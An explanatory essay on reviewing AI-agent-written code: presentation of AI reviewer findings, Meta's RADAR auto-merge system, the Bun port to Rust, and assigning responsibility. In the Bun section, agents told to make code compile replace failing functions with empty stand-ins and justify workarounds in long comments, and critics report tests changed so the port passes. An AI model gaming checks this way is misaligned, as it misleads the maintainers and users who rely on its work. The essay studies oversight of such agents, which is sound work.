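The main objection to this order is that it takes too much of the reviewer's time. The reviewer finds and describes problems that the screen has already found, and then also reads the screen's comments. Tufano and colleagues accept that this order will not save time. If 1,000 changes a week each took the 42 minutes that an unaided review took in their experiment, the first readings alone would take 700 hours a week. A team whose agents submit that many changes could use this order only for a small, carefully chosen part of them.

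Spadini and colleagues point out that hiding comments also leads human reviewers to duplicate each other's work and learn less from one another. These problems are less serious when the hidden comments come from an AI reviewer, because it loses nothing by waiting and the human reviewer still reads its comments in the end.

A repair loop achieves part of the same effect with less effort. If the coding agent has already fixed most of the findings, few comments remain to draw the reviewer's attention. The reviewer could read the change first, then open the record of repaired findings.

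### Up front or on demand

Another way to protect the reviewer's own search is to have the AI reviewer answer questions instead of presenting a list. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at WirelessCar, a Swedish connected-car software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests of similar size. For one, the assistant began with a summary of the change and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question. The researchers rotated the two approaches between the pull requests. They designed the on-demand version partly in response to the evidence that highlighting some lines can make reviewers miss others.

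Most participants preferred the report up front, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Several said it gave them an overview they would otherwise have had to work out themselves. Some preferred the on-demand version for code they knew well, or when they wanted full control of the review. One thought the up-front report would make the most difference for colleagues who skim a change and approve it.

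Preferences are weak evidence here, because Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not measure how many defects anyone found. The arrangement people found most comfortable was also the most similar to the supplied reviews in the GPT-4 experiment. One participant worried about being "colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else as a result.

The same participant proposed a sequence that combines the advantages of both. The assistant would first summarise what the code does, then the developer would look for problems and only afterward ask the assistant whether there were any more. Unlike the up-front report, the summary would supply the context that people said they lacked without directing their attention to particular lines. It can still mislead if it describes what the change is supposed to do rather than what it does, as the Selenium description in CRBugBench did.

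An on-demand assistant also depends on the questions people ask. A participant at WirelessCar suspected that unclear questions had led to poor answers. A reviewer who has not thought of the seasonal sale will not ask whether the discount combines with it, so this arrangement needs at least one standard question at the end, such as "Are there any other problems?"

Collapsing the assistant's output is a compromise between showing and hiding it. Meta tested this with automated fixes for problems that human reviewers had raised in their comments. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw the suggested fixes spent 6.7% longer looking at each change than those who didn't. They felt responsible for checking the fixes as well as the original code. Meta then ran a second trial that collapsed the suggestions for reviewers, who could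 still open them, but showed them in full to the code's author. The increase in viewing time fell to 1.2%, which was not statistically significant, and authors applied the suggestions about as often as before.

The trials measured time, not defects, and the suggestions concerned problems that a person had already found. The trials still show that people feel obliged to read what a review tool presents, and that a small change in the display can remove much of that work. A team could apply this to minor findings by sending them in full to the coding agent or the author and collapsing them for the reviewer.

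### Order within the list

Reviewers examine what comes first more thoroughly. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug when its file came early in the review. Order can also change what kind of problem reviewers find. In an earlier study that Spadini and colleagues describe, developers who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests. They found the same number of defects in the main code, but fewer of its maintainability problems.

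Putting severe findings at the top therefore gives them the reviewer's best attention, as well as saving time. Participants at WirelessCar sometimes had difficulty telling important findings from minor ones, particularly in long reports. They asked for short comments that named the file and line. The correct findings in CRBugBench were mostly among the first three, so a tool could collapse later ones by default.

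Ranking the findings does not help a reviewer find problems that the screen missed. If the pull request also puts the files with the most findings first, files with none move to the end, where people are least likely to find a bug. A team that wants an independent human search could instead start the reviewer on important files for which the screen reported nothing. This suggestion is based on the evidence on file order, but these experiments did not test it.

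### Evidence that a reviewer can check

A reviewer is less likely to accept a wrong finding if it comes with evidence that is quick to check. What counts as good evidence may depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

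| What respondents said they do | Human-authored changes | AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
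| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents were more likely to use tests when checking AI-authored code, but less likely to treat them as enough to approve it. These answers are compatible because an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code. Some respondents described generated tests as superficial, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

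These are respondents' accounts of what they do, and their actual behaviour may differ. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may also have encouraged them to report a contrast. Experiments that label code as written by a person or by AI have produced mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite one with 385 developers, in which the label had no clear effect on whether they accepted a revision. More complex code, however, led them to accept more incorrect revisions. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers' ratings depended on the author's supposed seniority but not on whether the author had disclosed using AI. A team should not count on reviewers being more careful when a pull request says an agent wrote it.

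The survey suggests that a failing test is better evidence for a finding than a passing test is for a change. A failing test gives the reviewer a specific case to think through, which most respondents said they need to do before approving AI-authored code, whereas a passing test shows only that the code agrees with it. For the discount that customers can use twice, the finding could describe a customer with a 100-euro basket who enters a ten per cent code twice and pays 81 euros instead of the expected 90, which a reviewer can judge in seconds.

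The finding should show where the test's expected price came from. If the task description says that each code works once, the finding should quote that sentence. If the AI reviewer guessed the rule, the finding should present it as a question for whoever decides the shop's prices, because the failing test would otherwise make a guess look like a fact. Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that review tools distinguish tests that an agent merely generated from those whose expected results someone has checked independently.

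Better evidence mainly reduces errors of commission. It could increase omissions, since a reviewer who has just confirmed a serious bug may feel that the review has served its purpose. To counter this, the screen could also report what it did not examine. For the discount feature, it might report that no test covers refunds, that the AI reviewer did not open the seasonal-sale module, and that the agent's first two attempts at rounding prices failed. Each item gives the reviewer somewhere to look beyond the findings. Rahman and colleagues also propose making unresolved uncertainty visible, though their survey did not test whether this helps.

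Such a list should come from records of which tests ran and which files the AI reviewer opened. If a language model writes it from memory, it may leave out whatever it overlooked in the review. The list also has to be short, because a reviewer who gets 30 unexamined files with every change will soon ignore it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies of which evidence improves the review of AI-authored changes, and its candidates include records of validation and of the reasons for a change. Until a team has such results, it can try one format on half of its pull requests and compare what reviewers find in each half in code that the screen did not mention.

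## Deciding which changes may skip human review

Somebody still has to read each change, however clearly a review tool presents its findings, and Meta now has more changes than people have time to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each developer submitted 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, with AI agents accounting for over 80% of the increase. The changes that people merged also contained about twice as much code (up 105.9%). Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

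Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges a change without human review only if it passes every stage that applies to it. Changes that fail any of these stages go to a human reviewer.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR first sorts changes by where they came from, because the source determines which of the later stages apply.

| Source of the change | Track record needed | AI review of each change | Risk threshold |
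|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | No, but people must approve the program | No | None |
| A similar program that uses a language model | No | Yes | Varies by organisation |
| A runbook, a stored prompt that tells Meta's coding agent RACER how to do one type of job | Yes, over 60 days | Yes | Safest 20%, or safest 50% for approved runbooks |
| A person | No, but the author must meet job and experience requirements | Yes | Safest 5% by default |

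A fixed program needs only one review because its edits are predictable, although a mistake in the program would recur in every change. RACER's output varies, so Meta checks both the runbook and each change. A typical runbook contains instructions for the agent to remove unused code or fix linter warnings. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, 59% of them without human revisions.

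#### Track record, daily caps and excluded code

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures that affect a running service) in the past 60 days, and people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, because a short clean record is weak evidence. If a runbook's last *n* changes caused no incidents, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence range, which is 1% after 300 changes and 0.1% after 3,000.

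Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for runbooks with a good safety record. Caps keep one runbook from flooding the queue and limit the damage if a reliable runbook goes wrong, perhaps because someone has updated the model behind it. If the team takes two days to notice, a cap of 10 lets through at most 20 bad changes, and a cap of 2,000 lets through up to 4,000.

RADAR never lets code skip human review if it is open source, falls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting, or already requires additional reviews. Meta also permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names too, so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised. This is sensible, because an agent that weakens a test also weakens the check on later changes. But the filter is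 crude, since a runbook with a different name can also edit tests.

#### The risk score

The Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used it to decide which changes were safe enough to merge during a code freeze, when most merging stops. RADAR's thresholds are percentiles of this score. P5 admits the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half.

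Each organisation within Meta can choose its own threshold. One organisation has set its threshold so loosely for agents' changes that the score effectively no longer filters them, which leaves most of the decision to the AI reviewer.

A percentile is a relative standard. If Meta ranks each change against other recent ones, a P50 threshold will always admit the safer half, even if agents start submitting riskier work and that half becomes less safe. A team that uses percentiles should therefore also track how many incidents the admitted changes cause.

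#### The AI reviewer and the final delay

Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. Safe categories include formatting, comments, added tests and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes, possible slowdowns and large structural changes. The AI reviewer may approve a change only if every part is safe, it finds no sign of risk, and it rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. The model assigns this rating itself, so an 8 doesn't mean that 80% of such approvals are correct. A team copying this rule would have to compare its own reviewer's ratings with what happened to the changes afterwards.

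The change must also pass automated validation, such as builds and tests. An agent's change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. This safeguard works only if somebody looks at the change during that period. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay is or how many objections people raised.

If a change written by a person passes the checks, its author may merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If it also passes a stricter set of checks, no human review is required, though the author can still ask for one.

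### What a risk score leaves unread

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 weekly changes in the running example would cause an incident if nobody reviewed them.

| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |
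| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

A flagged change is six times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But reviewers who read only the flagged changes will miss the four dangerous ones among the other 900, however carefully they read.

Whether routing is worthwhile depends on how well people would review without it. If careful reviewers stop half of the dangerous changes they read, they would stop five of the ten by reading all 1,000 changes, and three by reading only the flagged changes, which include six of the ten. But if 1,000 changes are too many to read carefully and hurried reviewers stop only one dangerous change in five, reading everything stops two. With this score, routing prevents more incidents whenever hurried reviewers would catch less than 60% of what careful ones would.

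RADAR's thresholds are stricter than the one in this illustration. If the four missed changes were spread evenly over the unflagged 900, about two would be in the safest 500 (P50), one in the safest 200 (P20) and 0.2 in the safest 50 (P5). A useful score should put fewer missed changes in these groups, because it also ranks the changes within the 900. RADAR's other stages should reduce the remaining risk.

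Past incidents may also mislead a team about which changes are safe to leave unread. If people reviewed most changes before merging, the incident record leaves out the defects they caught. Suppose reviewers at the online shop always catch rounding errors in the pricing code. These errors never cause an incident, so a score trained only on incidents may rate pricing changes as safe. If the shop then stops reviewing pricing changes, the rounding errors will reach customers. When building or testing its score, a team can reduce this problem by also counting serious defects that reviewers found before merging.

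### What Meta's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. Adams and colleagues report that people reverted RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and that RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Statistical tests indicate that these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gaps could still come entirely from how RADAR selects changes. In the worked example, unflagged changes cause incidents at about one thirteenth the rate of flagged ones, even though nobody has yet treated the two groups differently. RADAR selects changes much more strictly, and it also excludes sensitive code and anything the AI reviewer rates as risky. Suppose the changes RADAR merged would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes if humans had reviewed them. Skipping review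 would then have doubled their incident rate to the one fiftieth that Meta reported.

Both of the paper's rates are based on all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. Some of these presumably went to people, who may have merged them. An unmerged change can't cause an incident, so counting it makes the rate look lower. If none of the 200,000 were merged, excluding them would raise the revert rate from a third of the rate for other changes to about half, and the incident rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 31. The results would still be good, but less striking.

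Incidents and reverts are also incomplete measures of harm, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a change as a precaution. Faults in changes that nobody has read might take longer to trace, which would make RADAR's record look better than it is.

A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. Faults usually seem easier to spot in hindsight, so this judgement deserves some weight. However, the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided.

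Meta also tested loosening the threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and the researchers conclude that the looser threshold did not reduce safety. But they don't report the approval rate at P25, and their incident and revert rates cover all 535,290 changes, so a rise in incidents among the newly admitted changes could be hidden in the total.

Adams and colleagues write that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, which would be a cut of 70%, or that they took 330% longer, which would be a cut of 77%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Simple changes probably get through human review faster too, so RADAR may not account for all of either reduction.

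### The comparison that would settle it

Meta could measure the effect of skipping human review by taking changes that RADAR has approved and sending a random half of them to a human reviewer before merging. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so any difference in incidents or reverts would come from the review.

Such a trial would need roughly 240,000 changes in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in incidents from 1 to 2 per 10,000 changes. At ten minutes per change, the human reviews alone would take 40,000 hours. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, and detecting a rise in reverts from 1% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 changes per group. RADAR approves that many changes in a few busy days.

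It would be quicker to count the serious problems that people find in the group they review, since these would otherwise have been merged. Random audits of skipped changes use the same idea, and even a small team can run them.

Meta may already have the data for a weaker test. When it moved the threshold from P25 to P50, changes with scores between those two points no longer needed human review if they passed the other stages. Meta could compare incidents and reverts in this band before and after the move, and use the bands on either side, where the rule stayed the same, to account for other trends. Results for this band alone would be more informative than totals for all of RADAR's changes.

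### Arguments over merging without human review

Practitioners disagree about whether human review is still necessary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes their arguments, using a sample of 3,100 documents from engineering blogs and Reddit. Language models labelled the passages, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of which factors affect which others. The sources include vendors promoting their products and a disproportionate number of enthusiastic early adopters, so the paper can show what people argue but not whether they are right. It treats it as settled that fully automated review is faster, but leaves open whether it makes code quality and security better or worse.

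Supporters of full automation argue that AI reviewers find real defects, can follow connections between files that people overlook, and respond within minutes. Human reviewers have more code than they can read and often skim it, so supporters compare the AI reviewer with a tired colleague who approves a change after a quick look. By that standard, the AI reviewer may well do better. Opponents say that AI reviewers notice style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and that they confidently report security holes in safe code.

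Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to find out whether software production could run "lights-off", with AI both writing and reviewing the code. They conclude that people still have a role because AI reviewers miss bugs, especially in complex changes and private code. This is a good argument against removing human review everywhere, but a weaker one against removing it for simple changes, where AI reviewers miss less and people probably have less to add.

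#### Can a machine check what people wanted?

Another objection to skipping human review is that automated checks can't establish whether the code does what people wanted. Suppose an agent is asked to add a discount to an online shop, and the task description doesn't mention the shop's seasonal sale. The tests and the AI reviewer may both accept code that lets customers combine the discount with the sale. More repair rounds won't help, because they remove only the faults that the checks can detect.

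Some practitioners add that agent-written code is hard to review because nobody can explain why it was written that way. One of them wrote, "You can't meaningfully review code you didn't write and don't understand." This is also a problem for human review, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the shop wanted can't learn it by reading the code carefully. The useful check comes from someone who does know, such as the person who set the pricing rules, who may learn more from trying the feature than from reading the code.

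The objection therefore matters most for new features and changes to business rules. When a change is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as the removal of unused code, the old program shows what people wanted. Most of RADAR's safe categories cover changes of this kind. However, the AI reviewer can also approve changes to behaviour if it judges them correct and low-risk, and the objection applies to RADAR in those cases.

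#### Routing as a compromise

Supporters of routing would keep human review for the changes that need it most. One practitioner proposed that "only material changes require human sign-off" and that routine ones go through automated validation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that such a policy shortens waiting times and that requiring human review of every change lengthens them. Yang and colleagues advise teams to put more human and automated effort into more complex changes.

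Routing works only if the team can recognise a material change in advance, so the score has to reflect what the code controls as well as how complex the change is. A one-line edit to the tax rate could do great harm, while a long edit to the help pages is almost harmless. Agents and developers may also learn which changes skip review. If small changes do, someone in a hurry can split a risky change into five small ones that each look safe. The team can guard against this by scoring all the changes for one task together.

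The team also loses some of its knowledge of the code when changes skip review, because nobody reads them. Adams and colleagues say that this trade-off currently favours automation, since the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but that the balance may shift as RADAR handles more. They base this on a network analysis for which the paper gives no figures.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests in public projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had run the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether this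 developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### The Bun port

In May 2026, the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, merged over a million lines of code that AI agents had written in 11 days. A reviewer would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night, to keep up. Bun's founder describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The AI company Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model, Claude.

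The agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after the program had released it, or from never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program can run, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe". Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the original structure, and planned to reduce the unsafe sections later.

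He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One found that the new code freed memory another component was still using, a bug that the Rust compiler had missed.

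The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions instead of their code. Before the merge, Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, passed on all six supported platforms.

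Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that these tests had failed to catch the bugs that prompted the move to Rust, so they cannot show that a million lines of code nobody has reviewed work correctly. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun over its programming practices, but he is right about the tests. His objection is weaker against the whole process, which also relied on the Rust compiler and the AI reviewers. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a trade-press report from May, cites critics' claims that the developers had changed some tests to let the Rust version pass, and that users were reporting bugs the Zig version did not have.

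The results since the merge are encouraging but inconclusive. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the new version but is little evidence of that version's quality. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, its longest gap in years. He also counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account, up from 1,277 less than three weeks earlier, so agents were proposing changes much faster than the project was dealing with them. On 20 August, Bun (2026) announced the first stable version with the Rust code. This version fixed over 2,900 issues, but the announcement does not separate old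 bugs from any that the port introduced.

About 14 weeks passed between the merge and the stable release, and for much of that time Claude Code's users were in effect testing the new code. The port was also unusually well suited to merging without full human review, because the old program defined what the new one should do, the tests were extensive, and an engineer who knew the code well supervised the work. A new feature such as the shop's discount code has no old version to compare it with.

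### A first rule for a small team

A small team can use much of RADAR's approach without training a model to score risk. It could start by sorting changes into simple categories and letting a category skip human review only when mistakes in it would be easy to notice and undo.

| Change at the online shop | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic formatting by an approved program | Merge after tests | The edit is predictable |
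| Removing unused code | Merge after tests, AI review and a delay | Behaviour should stay the same |
| A new page layout | Short human review | Tests can't judge the design |
| Discount, tax or payment rules | Full human review | Someone must confirm the rule, and errors would cost money |
| Tests, or the rules for skipping review | Full human review | A mistake would weaken the checks on later changes |

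For the first few months, the shop could have people review every change and record what they find in those that would have skipped review under these rules. If reviewers find no serious defects in 300 such changes, the true rate of serious defects could still be as high as 1%. The shop might accept that rate for unused code, where it can undo a mistake in minutes. It could then let at most ten changes a day skip review at first and, as Meta does with its runbooks, require 60 days without an incident before a type of change qualifies again.

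## Assigning responsibility for agent-written changes

Suppose the online shop merges its discount feature and customers start using the same discount code twice. The developer who gave the agent its task assumed that the reviewer would test for this. The reviewer relied on the passing tests, and nobody had told the engineer who runs the screen that each discount code should work only once. All three can reasonably blame someone else, so a team should decide before a merge who is responsible for what.

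Reviewers already hesitate when it is unclear who is responsible for a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports other answers from the same 239 practitioners, found that before they start to review AI-authored code, 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain it.

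### Four roles

The shop could divide the responsibility like this:

| Role | What this person must do before the merge | What this person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Person who set the task | Read the final change, try the feature and be able to explain the code | Whether the change does what the team wanted |
| Human reviewer | Read the change and test its riskiest behaviour independently | The decision to accept it |
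| Code owner | Confirm any business rule in the change and agree to maintain the result | Faults and upkeep after the merge |
| Screen maintainer | Test the checks on past bugs and approve any change to their instructions | What the screen looks for and which changes skip review |

The person who set the task is responsible for reading the agent's change before it goes to review, and this is the easiest duty to neglect. Human authors come to know their code by writing it, but someone who delegates a change to an agent has to read it to learn what it does. If they don't, the reviewer becomes the first person to read it and has nobody to ask about it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept a human-written revision without further explanation if it had passed the tests and supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, but only 19.7% were likely to accept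 an AI-written one under the same conditions. The questionnaire always asked about human-written code first and stressed explanation more in the AI version, so the real gap is probably smaller.

The screen maintainer doesn't need to read each change, but a mistake in the screen's instructions affects all of them. A developer should not be able to tell the AI reviewer to ignore the pricing module in the same pull request that changes that module. Whoever allows a type of change to skip human review takes over the reviewer's responsibility for those changes.

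In a small team, one person may hold several of these roles, such as reviewer and code owner. But if the person who set the task also reviews the change, nobody else has accepted it.

### Who counts as the author

*Separation of duties* is the rule that no one person can control every step of a sensitive process. In accounting, where the rule is familiar, an employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. In software, authors can't approve their own changes. A second person might notice what the author overlooked, and someone who steals one developer's password can't use that account alone to put code into the product.

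If a team treats the agent as the author, the developer who set the task counts as an independent reviewer and may approve the result. The change then reaches customers after only one person has seen it. That person is also badly placed to notice a misunderstanding, because their own task description may have caused it. GitHub avoids this problem with its own agent by counting the person who requested the change as the author. Applying this rule everywhere would require another reader for the many agent-written pull requests that only the developer running the agent has examined.

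The rule works only if the platform records who set the task. If an agent submits its work through a separate account that the platform does not link to a person, the developer who set the task can approve the change as any colleague could. If agents use people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, one developer's agent could approve a change by another developer's agent without either developer reading it. A team can prevent both problems by giving each agent its own account, without the right to approve or merge, and by naming in every pull request the person who set the task.

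A reviewer who tells an agent how to change its code can become an author of that code. Suppose the reviewer of a discount feature tells the agent to move the pricing rule into another module and then approves the new version. Nobody else has examined that design. This hardly matters for a small correction, since ordinary review comments also lead to edits, but after a major redesign the team should ask another person to review it.

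### Whether an AI reviewer's approval should count

GitHub now lets teams choose whether an AI reviewer's approval counts towards the required number of approvals. Even if the AI reviewer finds more defects than a hurried person would, its approval is a weak form of separation of duties. The reviewer may use the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and the same developer may have written the instructions for both.

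An AI reviewer also can't take responsibility if the change goes wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Alami and colleagues, based on 16 interviews and simulated group reviews, which found that peer review can turn one developer's responsibility into a shared one. Using a language model as the reviewer disrupts this sharing because it relies on colleagues holding each other accountable, and a model cannot take part in that.

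An AI reviewer's verdict is clearer when it is recorded as a check, next to the test results, and the word "approval" is reserved for people. If a rule requires two approvals and an AI reviewer supplies one, only one person needs to accept the change. A team that introduced the rule to have two people read its payment code should not let an AI reviewer's approval count for that code.

An auditor or regulator may also not accept an approval that the platform's settings allow. Meta, for instance, never lets RADAR approve code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A team that faces an audit should check with the auditor before replacing any human approval.

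### A person who decides whether the AI review is enough

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) propose giving people a role between full review and no review. A language model reviews every change, and the author corrects and resubmits it until the model has no more suggestions or reaches a set limit. A person called the *Review Responsible* then decides, based on how critical or complex the change is, whether it can merge or other people should review it too.

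The researchers based the proposal on a test of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged 492 AI-written solutions to short Python problems. Given the problem description, GPT-4o correctly told working code from faulty code 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 63.9% of the time. GPT-4o also accepted only 42% of 164 correct reference solutions. Current models are much stronger, so these error rates are now weak evidence about whether a team needs the role. The researchers also want to preserve accountability and shared knowledge of the code, and that reason still applies with better models. They did not test the proposed process.

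The Review Responsible has a lot to read. At two minutes per change, the 1,000 weekly changes in the running example would take 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. Two minutes is enough to see that a change affects tax rates, but not to find what the AI reviewer missed, so the role is better suited to judging how important a change is than whether it is correct. Fixed rules could handle obvious cases, such as formatting and payment code, and leave the rest to the Review Responsible. Nobody should hold the role for changes they requested, because they would be deciding whether their own work needs another reader.

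Cihan and colleagues have the code's author make the corrections, rather than the model, so that a person is accountable for them. A repair loop removes this safeguard because the coding agent makes the corrections. The closest substitute is to have the person who set the task read the repaired version before it reaches the Review Responsible.

### What GitHub's records show

Public records give some idea of who reviews agents' work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, AI reviewers alone handled 58.8%, people alone 10.1%, and both together 31.1%.

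The researchers also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. The table gives shares of all pull requests, including those without a review.

| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, same projects | Human-written, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
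| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

The high share of agent-written pull requests without a review seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Within the same projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have a review than people's, and about 30% of each had some human participation. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. The comparison does not account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

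The human comments in these reviews differed much more. Duma and colleagues sorted them by wording. In 28.4% of the 11,118 human comments on the full set of agent-written pull requests, people steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a linter failure. Another 7.1% were commands to other automated tools. Within the same projects, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% on people's. A manual check of 800 comments agreed with the sorting in 96.5% of cases.

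The other 64.5% of human comments counted as human review, a category that includes detailed criticism of the code but also "thanks", merge notices and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation but could not do so consistently. The share of comments that evaluate the code is therefore below 64.5%, by an unknown amount.

Steering an agent can involve reading its code carefully, but it doesn't have to. A reviewer who tells the agent to refuse a second use of a discount code has probably understood the feature, but asking it to fix a failed check requires only seeing that the check failed. A team that counts both as human review will overestimate how closely people examine agents' code.

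### Why a logged approval is weak evidence

An approval in GitHub's log records which account accepted which version and when, but not whether anyone read, ran or understood the code. A reviewer who spends an hour on a change and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who approves it immediately. Duma and colleagues therefore had to treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although some may have been carefully reviewed and approved without comment.

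An auditor can still use the log to answer some questions. If the discount feature fails, however, the shop will want to know whether anybody considered repeated use, and the log can't show that.

Longer comments and descriptions are not a reliable remedy, because an agent can write them too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* makes this point about descriptions, which used to show that an author had thought about a change. It proposes a "stewardship trace" that records what the agent generated, what a person revised, which tests ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code.

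For the discount feature, the reviewer might write: "I entered the same code twice on the test site, and it refused the second one. I did not check refunds." Someone investigating a later failure could compare this note with the test site's log and would know that the reviewer had not checked refunds. If the team turns the note into a compulsory form, people will probably let their agents fill it in, so one or two specific statements that someone can verify are more useful than a long checklist.

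### Changes from strangers

Maintainers of open-source projects review changes from people they have never met and may never hear from again. An agent lets a stranger produce a change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether it is correct and maintain it for years. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* complained that AI may save the author ten minutes but "costs the reviewer an hour". Among all respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

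Screening moves some of this work back to the contributor, who has to satisfy the checks before a maintainer looks. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests from newcomers, 20 of them good, and each takes a maintainer half an hour to review. The screen rejects 70% of the poor ones and 10% of the good ones. The maintainer now reviews 42 pull requests instead of 100, which takes 21 hours instead of 50, and the project loses two good contributions.

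But the mistakes may mostly affect newcomers. They don't know the project's unwritten conventions, so a check for them will flag newcomers' work more often. They are also less able to tell when an AI reviewer's comment is wrong, so they may spend an evening on a needless correction or give up. If the screen turned away 40% of the good pull requests instead of 10%, the project would lose eight of the 20 and save the maintainer only three more hours.

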